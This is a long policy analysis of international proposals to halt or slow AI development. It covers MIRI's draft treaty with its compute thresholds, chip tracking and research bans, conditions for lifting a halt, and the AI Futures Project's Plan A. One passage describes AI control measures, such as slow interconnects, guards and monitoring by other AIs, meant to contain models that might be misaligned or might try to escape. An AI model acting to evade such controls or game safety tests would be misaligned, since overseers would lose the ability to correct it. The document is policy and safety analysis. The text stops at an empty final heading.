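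The organizers' plan for 2026 was more modest than the Call. They hoped that countries would endorse some initial red lines in India, and that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would define a clearer set. By the end of the year, they hoped, either a UN resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing countries would launch them. Even if every step had succeeded, governments would only have been starting to negotiate a treaty by the Call's deadline for having one in operation.

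Governments had not reached the agreement as of early December 2026. In a September statement, CeSIA and The Future Society were still asking them to open negotiations on thresholds and on an authority to verify them. At a summit in Barbados in November, the UN Secretary-General urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

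The last event on the organizers' calendar for 2026 is the G20 summit in the United States on 14 and 15 December. An agreement there is very unlikely. In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

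## MIRI's draft agreement to halt before superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published its draft agreement in November 2025 to give negotiators a starting point if American and Chinese leaders come to fear superintelligence. Scher and colleagues, who drafted it, concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. The draft has fifteen articles, with notes and arms control precedents, and is the most detailed treaty text among these proposals.

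Article I bars countries from developing ASI or permitting activities that "materially advance toward" it. The draft defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build ASI.

The halt would begin when the agreement enters into force and last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues don't want to wait for a warning because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. They also argue that governments can control training much more easily than the use of a dangerous model that already exists. Companies could still run and sell the models they had when the agreement began, whereas Miotti and Wasil's treaty would ban even possessing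 the larger ones.

### A council of two

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and both would have to consent to every decision. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the technical rules. The council would appoint the CTB's director-general for four years, and either country could veto the CTB's actions.

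Other members could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them. Since amendments would take effect once the council agreed, two governments could rewrite the obligations of all the others. Scher and colleagues think this reflects which countries lead in AI and lets the agreement change quickly. For Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, they suggest an arrangement like the one that lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

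### What each training run would require

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The CTB receives the code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors on site approve the run in writing; developers use only approved techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless the CTB grants an exemption |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited, with the same exception |

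The exemptions could cover safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The draft also closes a gap in Miotti and Wasil's treaty, which counted only 32-bit operations. Developers would count their actual operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever was higher.

The middle band covers some modest projects. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, each about three times as fast as an A100, cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so a laboratory that wanted to train a model on it for two weeks would need American and Chinese officials to visit and approve the run.

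The upper limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is about a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, and reaching it would cost roughly a million dollars. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the limit is low because nobody knows how much compute ASI would take. MIRI admits to "taking a gamble" that 10²⁴ FLOP would not be enough with the algorithms and data available when the agreement began. One reader thought 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough, but no government could enforce a limit that low, because a single H100 could perform that many operations in little more than a day.

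### Finding the chips

The training limits would have little effect if countries could hide chips, so Article V requires every country to move any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s into a facility it has declared to the CTB. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

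Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, which are easiest to find and could be used to break the rules fastest. They calculate training times by assuming that the chips run 8-bit arithmetic at half their full speed.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
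| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The targets roughly match the time each cluster would need to reach the prohibited level, but they don't match Article V, which gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate all covered clusters. The two-year target for the smallest clusters is probably more realistic.

Governments would find chips through sales records, mandatory reports, satellite images and electricity use. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Inspectors might visit aluminum smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that nobody had converted one into a data center. Police could run sting operations against smugglers, who, according to Scher and colleagues, had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

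New chips are easier to track because few factories make the most advanced ones. The CTB would track each chip from the factory to a declared data center, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap annual production to keep any country from building up enough spare capacity to race ahead after leaving the agreement.

MIRI concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor the sixteen-chip limit, and one member of its team guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would remain hidden. Even 10,000 H100s working together for a year could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three hundred times the prohibited level. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a single site of that size, so a cheating government would have to spread its chips out. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed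 training operations during an AI pause* announced a memory limit for unregistered clusters to make such distributed training harder.

### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors would also have to tell whether the chips in a declared data center were running an old model or training a new one. The draft allows cameras, resident inspectors, power measurements and reruns of declared work to check that the operator described it honestly. Operators might also have to connect their chips with slower cables, because training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. MIRI published a project on this method in July 2026.

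Scher and colleagues estimate that secure monitoring devices built into the chips would take two to five more years to develop. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, similarly concluded that countries could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Until the devices are ready, inspectors would need continuous access to the data centers. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

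This makes the draft less dependent on new technology than it first appears. But under the fallback, a country that accepted the agreement so it could keep using existing AI might have to keep its chips off for years.

### How better algorithms wear away a compute limit

Even perfect monitoring of chips would not stop AI capabilities from advancing, because algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years.

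Suppose that when the agreement begins, training a model able to automate AI research would take 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the permitted maximum. The table shows what happens if research continues at three speeds.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after two years | Time until it fits under 10²⁴ FLOP | Time until it fits under 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
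| 20 times | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

At the middle speed, a developer could train the model within the legal maximum after about eighteen months. After a little over three years, the university laboratory could train it in a week without telling anyone.

The slowest speed comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues that covered 2012 to 2023. Scher and colleagues use this study in the draft. The faster speeds come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which examined models from 2023 to 2025 and included training done after the main run. Different ways of averaging the data gave factors of 16 and 60. The author expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200. Readers objected that newer models may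 score well partly because developers tune them to the tests, which would exaggerate the gain. The author accepted this as an important limitation.

Other estimates are lower but still large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI puts the fall at several times a year and possibly ten or more, though it warns that the estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. Even so, a halt meant to last decades would fail at any of these speeds.

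The CTB could lower the training limits to keep up, but it would also have to monitor smaller clusters. If the sixteen-chip limit fell by a factor of three each year, it would be about five chips after one year, two after two years and a fifth of a chip after four, which is within the range of an ordinary home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

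Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. A sudden improvement of that size would leave the CTB little time to react.

### Restricting the research

Article VIII is meant to prevent this erosion by restricting work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training across scattered sites, on better AI chips and on methods for making them. A research division of the CTB would decide which work countries had to monitor and which they had to ban. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

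For the hundredfold margin in the example to last twenty years, the restrictions would have to keep the compute needed from falling by more than about a fifth each year. A member of MIRI's team guessed that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithmic progress might drop to a third of its present rate. At the middle speed in the table, the margin would then last about four and a half years instead of one and a half, which is useful but far short of twenty years.

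Limits on chips might also slow research. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of the measured algorithmic progress may come from using more compute, because some improvements save far more compute at large scale. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. But other early research found that developers made about two-thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than sixteen H100s. A cap might therefore block the biggest discoveries but allow most of the smaller ones, whose gains would still add up.

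Improvements in training data would also be difficult to restrict. Epoch AI suggests that they might account for most of the gain attributed to algorithms. The draft's definition of AI methods includes choosing and generating data, and inspectors would see the data used in monitored runs. They could check code against a list of approved techniques fairly easily, but would find it harder to judge whether a new collection of textbooks and solved problems amounted to banned research.

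The least finished part of the agreement is its definition of what the ban covers. One reader summarized Article VIII as setting up a committee to decide what counts as research toward human-level AI, then banning that research. A member of the team replied that the team did not have good answers about the details and might make them its next big project.

The draft has legal precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even outside government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that American courts have never settled whether applying this rule to private citizens is constitutional. A similar rule for AI would cover a much larger field, where most of the basic knowledge is already published.

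### Checking on researchers

To verify the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organizations. OpenAI, for example, might switch to only building products with existing models, while auditors from both countries checked that it had stopped trying to make better ones.

Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few people do the work. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that frontier development depends on perhaps a few hundred people. A government that recruited many of them for a secret project would have trouble hiding their absence. A wider definition would make the task much harder, since about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

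Inspectors could also use the list of approved techniques to detect banned research. An unfamiliar method in a monitored training run would be evidence that somebody had been doing it. Whistleblowers could report violations confidentially, and members would have to offer them and their families asylum.

All of this assumes that people do the research. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that interviews and employment records would be far less effective once AI systems could do it. Barnett, one of the agreement's four authors, regards a model that can substantially automate AI research as catastrophically dangerous even if it cannot cause a disaster directly. Once such models existed, governments would have to watch what models were doing as well as what companies were training. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, so governments would need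 to monitor many small clusters too.

Deleting the model would not solve the problem either, because a country could not prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy. The largest freely available models take up about a terabyte and fit on a cheap portable drive. Barnett lists fifteen ways that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the development of a dangerous model.

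In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing AI systems could speed up the creation of ASI very much by doing research, so their draft could let companies keep running them. Since then, AI has taken over much of the coding at leading laboratories. If governments adopted the draft now, they would probably need to monitor how models are used, which its authors hoped to avoid.

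### Countries that cheat, leave or stay out

Any member could ask for a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. The host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and could face up to twenty such visits a year. But both council members would have to approve each inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Either could also block a formal finding that it had broken the agreement.

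The draft partly makes up for this by relying on American and Chinese spy agencies. The CTB would give both governments everything it learned, and each would reach its own conclusions. Article XII lets any member act on credible evidence that somebody is trying to build ASI in violation of the agreement. Sanctions and appeals to the UN Security Council would normally come first. As a last resort, a member could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data center, and the others promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

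Enforcement between the two leading powers would thus rest on the threat of force, much as it does without a treaty. Scher and colleagues say they wrote the threat into the agreement to make deterrence clearer and to limit abuse. A government that used force would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed. The council would review the attack, but the United States or China could veto an unfavorable verdict on its own attack. Nuclear-armed rivals might also disagree about what counts as proportionate force.

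Members could not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, and those countries would face the same possible use of force. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. MIRI argues that near-universal membership is unnecessary as long as the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

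One reader asked how such a coalition would stop a Latin American drug cartel, which would have plenty of money and might recruit disaffected AI researchers. A member of the team called this a non-trivial problem and compared it to keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. He expected legal demand for chips to remain strong, leaving few unused ones for a cartel to acquire.

A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their exit terms are much tougher than that treaty's, which makes it harder to imagine a great power accepting them.

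### Which obligations depend on a condition

The ban on large training runs has no trigger, but several other obligations do.

| Condition | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| An outdated training limit, cluster size or research rule creates a security risk | A new rule takes effect at once for 30 days | The director-general, then the council |
| A monitored run shows worrying capabilities or behavior | That run, or a whole class of runs, pauses | The CTB |
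| Inspectors can't verify how chips are being used | The operator switches them off | The CTB |
| There is credible evidence of an attempt to build ASI | Sanctions, or force as a last resort | Any member, with review by the council |

The emergency power in the first row is the main defense against an unexpected improvement in algorithms, but a tighter limit lapses after thirty days unless both council members approve it. If the United States and China disagreed about how fast algorithms were improving, the old limit would return while the models it allowed became more capable.

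The CTB would test models from monitored runs to see whether the limits needed changing. These tests would give the council better evidence than Miotti and Wasil's yearly conference would have had, but would not oblige the two governments to act on it.

### A path to adoption

MIRI does not expect governments to accept all of this at once. Its *Summary* describes a sequence in which the United States and China first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each country starts tracking its own chips and research, and the two share limited information. They then set up secure channels between senior officials, disclose the capabilities of their most consequential systems and warn each other before major training runs.

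Once the first countries have tested ways to verify compliance, they would negotiate binding limits and invite others to join. The coalition would use the halt to study how to build superintelligence safely and to prepare for its effects. MIRI suggests that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure might create the political will for such an agreement, and notes that many policies look impossible until shortly before governments adopt them.

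The early steps are sensible even for governments that doubt the danger, since they would make a later agreement easier without stopping any training. But the full sequence would take time, and in November 2025 MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect in one to two years. If algorithms improved twentyfold a year for two years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then achieve what took 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. If negotiators kept the draft's number, the limit would therefore be much weaker than the one MIRI chose.

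### Objections and replies

Readers who shared MIRI's concern about superintelligence still disagreed about how strict the halt should be. One suggested raising the sixteen-chip limit to 64, since a sixteen-chip cluster would need about 2,000 years to match the largest existing training runs, of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A member of the team replied that the cluster should instead be compared with the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which sixteen chips could reach in two years. This reply is consistent with the rest of the draft but depends on accepting that much lower limit.

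One critic raised a more fundamental objection, that restricting AI research would also slow *alignment research*, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The critic argued that this work benefits from experiments on capable models and from using those models as assistants. The critic agreed that the world might need to halt for decades, but did not think this was certain, and suggested that it might be better to keep building the most capable systems that people could still control. This approach is close to the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

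Scher and colleagues consider that too dangerous. They argue that early human-level systems might not be able to solve the problem, and that more capable ones might not be trustworthy enough to help. As a compromise, another participant in the discussion suggested letting safety researchers ask the international body for permission to run large experiments they needed. The draft's exemptions would allow this, although a council with two vetoes might not grant many such requests.

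The critic also worried that a government or company might abandon a long halt, and reported that such regimes had often broken down in war games. This is a strong objection to relying on a thirty-year halt, but a weaker reason not to begin one, because people could resume development earlier if alignment research went well.

Another reader asked why a superpower would permanently sign away control. The team member who replied said he was not an expert on withdrawal terms and expected countries to negotiate them. He thought frightened leaders would compare joining, which would give them access to chips and existing AI, with staying out and losing both. That comparison might persuade a smaller country, but it is less persuasive for the United States and China, because the coalition that would deny them chips does not exist until they join.

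## Conditions for ending a halt

ControlAI's twenty years is only a planning target for the length of a halt, and MIRI's halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* is the best-known attempt to be more specific. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

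The institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the conservative commentator Steve Bannon alongside the two men named in its headline. Five Nobel laureates also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

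Much of the criticism concerned the clause on lifting the ban. According to thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the policy analyst Dean Ball would have stayed silent if the signatories had rejected superintelligence forever. The phrase "until proven safe" worried him because he didn't see how existing research could continue under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who signed, had assumed the clause was a compromise to win over people like Ball. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone defined "child" or "labor".

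"Proven safe" is Ball's phrase, not the statement's. Scientists could reach a consensus that the risk was acceptably low without having a proof, and thezvi, who also signed, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. But the statement is stricter than a later declaration, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*. *Say No To Reckless AI* repeats both conditions but asks for consensus that superintelligence "can" be developed safely, where the statement has "will". Experts might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company in a race would follow it. In that case, the statement's ban would continue.

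### Who would certify the conditions

The statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition holds. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, defines scientific consensus as general agreement among a field's experts, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. He found no genuine mechanism for reaching consensus on AI policy and proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, create one.

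Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments and organizations nominate its experts, who argue until they agree instead of voting. Their reports record dissent and express remaining uncertainty on a fixed scale of likelihood. This would suit a treaty fairly well, but the parties would still have to decide how much uncertainty "consensus" allows. The process is also slow, with six full assessments in 37 years. NeurIPS also depends heavily on AI companies for funding. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, which seems optimistic if the conference's verdict would free those companies to build their most valuable product.

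The nearest existing body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. It assesses evidence but has no power to lift a ban. In September 2026, its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* reported no assurance that people can reliably keep today's AI agents under control.

Public support is easier to measure, but the results are also easier to misread. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a US poll in which 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who didn't choose the status quo as an opponent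 of a race. A government eager to resume development could interpret its own poll just as loosely. A treaty would need to specify the question, the level of support required and the countries surveyed in advance.

One of thezvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, avoids the certification problem by setting different rules for different systems. Its summary gives no condition for lifting the ban on superintelligence, but the pause on other advanced AI would end once a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules. Anyone could check whether the regulator existed, but its existence would be weak evidence that the next model was safe.

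### What eight earlier treaties lack

Finke looked for precedents in eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice needed to leave | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) | 15 years, renewable | 6 months | Nobody; it expired |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Until at least the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty |
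| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, later extended indefinitely | 3 months | North Korea, though many members don't recognize this |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement | No end date | 1 year, after an initial three | United States, twice |
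| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and its Montreal Protocol | No end date | 1 year, after an initial four | Nobody |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a later date for Japan's notice, both apparently slips.)

None of these agreements includes criteria for deciding that it has achieved its purpose and can end. They mostly cover how a single dissatisfied state can leave. This omission matters little in a ban on biological weapons, because the parties never expect to need those weapons again, but it is a serious defect in a halt that most of its supporters want to end someday.

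Under general treaty law, the parties to a treaty with no exit clause can still end it at any time if they all agree. In rare cases, one party can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw as grounds for ending it. Finke thinks the most likely such change would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members.

### Choosing between the candidates

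Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have capped training compute, and that none of them can switch off another's chips. A relaxation condition would raise the cap, probably in several steps. Finke judges the candidates by four qualities, in order of importance:

1. *Accuracy*: the condition holds only if the parties have adequately dealt with AI's risks, even when somebody tries to manipulate it.
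2. *Preservation of sovereignty*: a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out.
3. *Verifiability*: everyone can tell whether the condition holds.
4. *Precedent*: something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

Finke puts accuracy first on the assumption that the parties fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but also expect large economic gains from resuming safely. Less worried governments would care more about the other three. Sovereignty matters because a state that felt trapped could break the agreement, and the other parties would have no way to switch off its chips.

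Finke's grades on the top three qualities are as follows.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | High | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | Low | High |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
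| Parties specify the condition later | Not graded | High | Not graded |

*Preparedness* covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. It is the only candidate with a high grade for accuracy, but Finke says how to measure it is an open problem, so its medium grade for verifiability seems too high.

One way to measure the risk is to ask a council of experts to estimate the chance that unrestricted AI development would cause human extinction within, say, 25 years. Finke writes that the agreement should end if this chance is substantially lower with the agreement than without it. That is backwards, since such a reduction in risk would be a strong reason to keep the agreement. Presumably the agreement should end once ending it would add little risk. Governments might still hesitate to accept the council's answer, because they could be more or less cautious than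 the experts, or care more about unemployment than about rogue AI.

The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Finke sketches three possibilities:

- a mathematical proof that an AI system meets its safety requirements
- a capable model that produces nothing harmful while well-paid testers try to make it do so
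- a capable model whose outputs researchers can explain completely in terms of concepts that people understand

These conditions are more definite than a general consensus, but Finke recommends none of them and thinks none would be enough alone. Many developers consider the first intractable. Whether the second is met depends on how hard the testers try. In one set of trials that Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours without getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Ordinary use tests a model for much longer than either. If a million people each used a model for an hour a day, their combined use would pass 3,000 hours in under five minutes.

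### How interested parties could game a condition

Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy the relaxation condition whatever its purpose. If the condition were a test, they could train their models on similar questions until the models passed. If it were a date, they could spend the last year preparing for a burst of development, then lobby governments before the vote on renewal. Finke suggests that the parties might have to extend the restrictions to cover such preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

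Other groups might want the ban to outlast the danger. A country that was behind might prefer to keep the leader from advancing, and a company with a popular model might be glad that nobody could build a better one. An incident-based condition is especially easy for them to sabotage, because they could cause the incidents themselves. The AI Risk Repository, a database that Finke cites, lists 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so a few more might not look suspicious. But companies would have a reason to hide incidents. Even a year that truly had none would be weak evidence of safety, since the models in use would be less capable than those the parties might allow.

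Making a condition harder for one side to game often makes it easier for the other. Suppose a council has twenty experts and needs fifteen votes to raise the cap. Companies would have to win over fifteen members, but opponents could block the change with six. Under a simple majority, companies would need eleven votes and opponents ten. Similarly, if the agreement could end only after a particular country joined a global AI project, that country could keep the ban in force by staying out.

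### The argument for four months' notice

A state may also want to withdraw while the danger remains. Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on one scenario, in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data center for them. Finke wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country.

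Finke assumes that the limit is roughly what one American data center contributes to a current frontier training run. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, but builders have completed one frontier facility in about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would therefore need to be free of its obligations within four months. A four-month notice period would fall at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements, so most notice periods are longer.

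The argument depends on members noticing the construction immediately. If they noticed two months late, the new data center could run for two months before they were free to respond. The argument also depends on a high limit on training compute. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand H100 chips could complete the largest permitted training run in 12 days, and an outsider might rent space for them in an existing building. Finke concedes that construction times could shrink if the agreement restricted smaller sites, and would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically catch up.

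Scher and colleagues set the notice period at 12 months for nearly the opposite reason, to allow time to ensure that a departing country can't build dangerous AI after it leaves. They also suggest stronger barriers that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licenses.

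Finke's shorter notice period makes it easier for a nervous government to join but also makes the halt more fragile. If one leading country gave notice, its rivals would have good reason to do the same the next day, and all of them could be racing again four months later.

### Five years or no fixed end

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the halt. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties themselves would have to accept the conditions. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. To make agreement easier, they could let a chosen group of members decide for everyone.

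The ozone treaties inspired this plan. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in 1985 before they knew what to restrict, and added binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Because AI develops much faster, Finke would impose the limits at the start and postpone only the decision about how to lift them. But better algorithms would make the cap less restrictive over time. If they became three times as efficient each year, a training run at the cap after five years would be equivalent to one using 243 times as much compute at the start.

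MIRI's researchers list more demanding possible conditions, including an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. These conditions appear in their explanation of the proposed agreement, but the articles on revision and duration contain no test for lifting the halt, and the agreement has no end date. The researchers think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

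A deadlock would therefore let the halt lapse under Finke's plan but prolong it under MIRI's. Under Finke's, a government that wanted the halt to end could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to expire. Under MIRI's, either leading power could use its veto to keep the halt going indefinitely, even if most scientists thought it was safe to end it.

MIRI's condition also has a practical difficulty that more time might not remove. Researchers would have to build their track record on models small enough to be legal, then persuade their colleagues that the same methods would work on a system far more capable than any they had tested.

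## The AI Futures Project's Plan A for a negotiated slowdown

Plan A is meant to avoid this difficulty by letting the legal models become steadily more capable, so that safety researchers can work on systems closer to the ones they fear. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published it in July 2026 as a year-by-year story called *AI 2040*. In the story, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the delay, companies would have built it in 2030.

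The AI Futures Project recommends this course and tries to predict what would happen if governments took it, but does not expect them to. The group wrote the plan as a story because it thinks most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

### From an agreement in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the story, a series of alarming AI advances leads to the slowdown, rather than a capability test. The advances persuade the American government that it has lost control of events, but the government won't slow down alone because it fears China. It proposes joint regulation, and China agrees in 2029. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the story but isn't one of its six authors, explains the later steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

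| Time | What happens | What must hold before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race | Each can monitor nearly all of the other's AI chips |
| Early 2030s | Companies train better models under a shared capability limit | Both governments raise the limit together |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at about the level of top human geniuses | People are very certain that the AIs are aligned |
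| About 2040 | AIs get the final say over such things as nuclear weapons | A proven way exists to align superintelligence |

Existing companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would still train and sell the models, and people everywhere could use them. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centers, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but they would have no real vote. The plan also confines AI-driven industry to monitored economic zones, because economic growth could start another race. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in a decade.

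During the pause in the mid-2030s, safety would depend mainly on *control*, which means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. The models would run in data centers with connections so slow that copying out their weights would take decades. Guards would search visitors for USB drives, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything the models did. Alexander concedes that none of this would contain a superintelligence. The measures are meant to let people get useful alignment research from models they can't yet fully trust. Alexander allows about ten years for that research, but the story's dates leave only about five.

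The last two conditions in the table are relaxation conditions, and they are at least as hard to certify as the ones in the Statement on Superintelligence. Alexander says the 2040 date for superintelligence is partly for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs advise it. People could rely on that advice only to the extent that they had evidence the AIs were aligned.

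### Finding the chips

The agreement must work even if each government expects the other to cheat. The two countries would order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and would trace existing chips through sales records. They would then move the chips into data centers that the other country's auditors could inspect. If the deal broke down, each country could destroy the other's computing power, which Plan A calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

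*Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country training a dangerous military AI on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. One reader asked why it would take so long, since the deal takes effect only about a year before companies would otherwise have reached superintelligence.

A country using 1.5% of its chips would need about 67 years to do the computing that all of them could do in one. But the secret project could use better algorithms as they appeared. If these cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, the hidden chips would be as useful after four years as the whole stock had been at the start. The ten-year estimate therefore depends heavily on how well the plan slows algorithmic progress.

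The monitoring equipment isn't ready either. Alexander thought in July that it would take one or two years. David (in Somerville) (2026) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* in December that governments wanting to pause training now would probably have to switch data centers off, then check compliance with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers reopen. So a government that adopted Plan A now might have to begin with something close to a halt.

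### Making all AI research public

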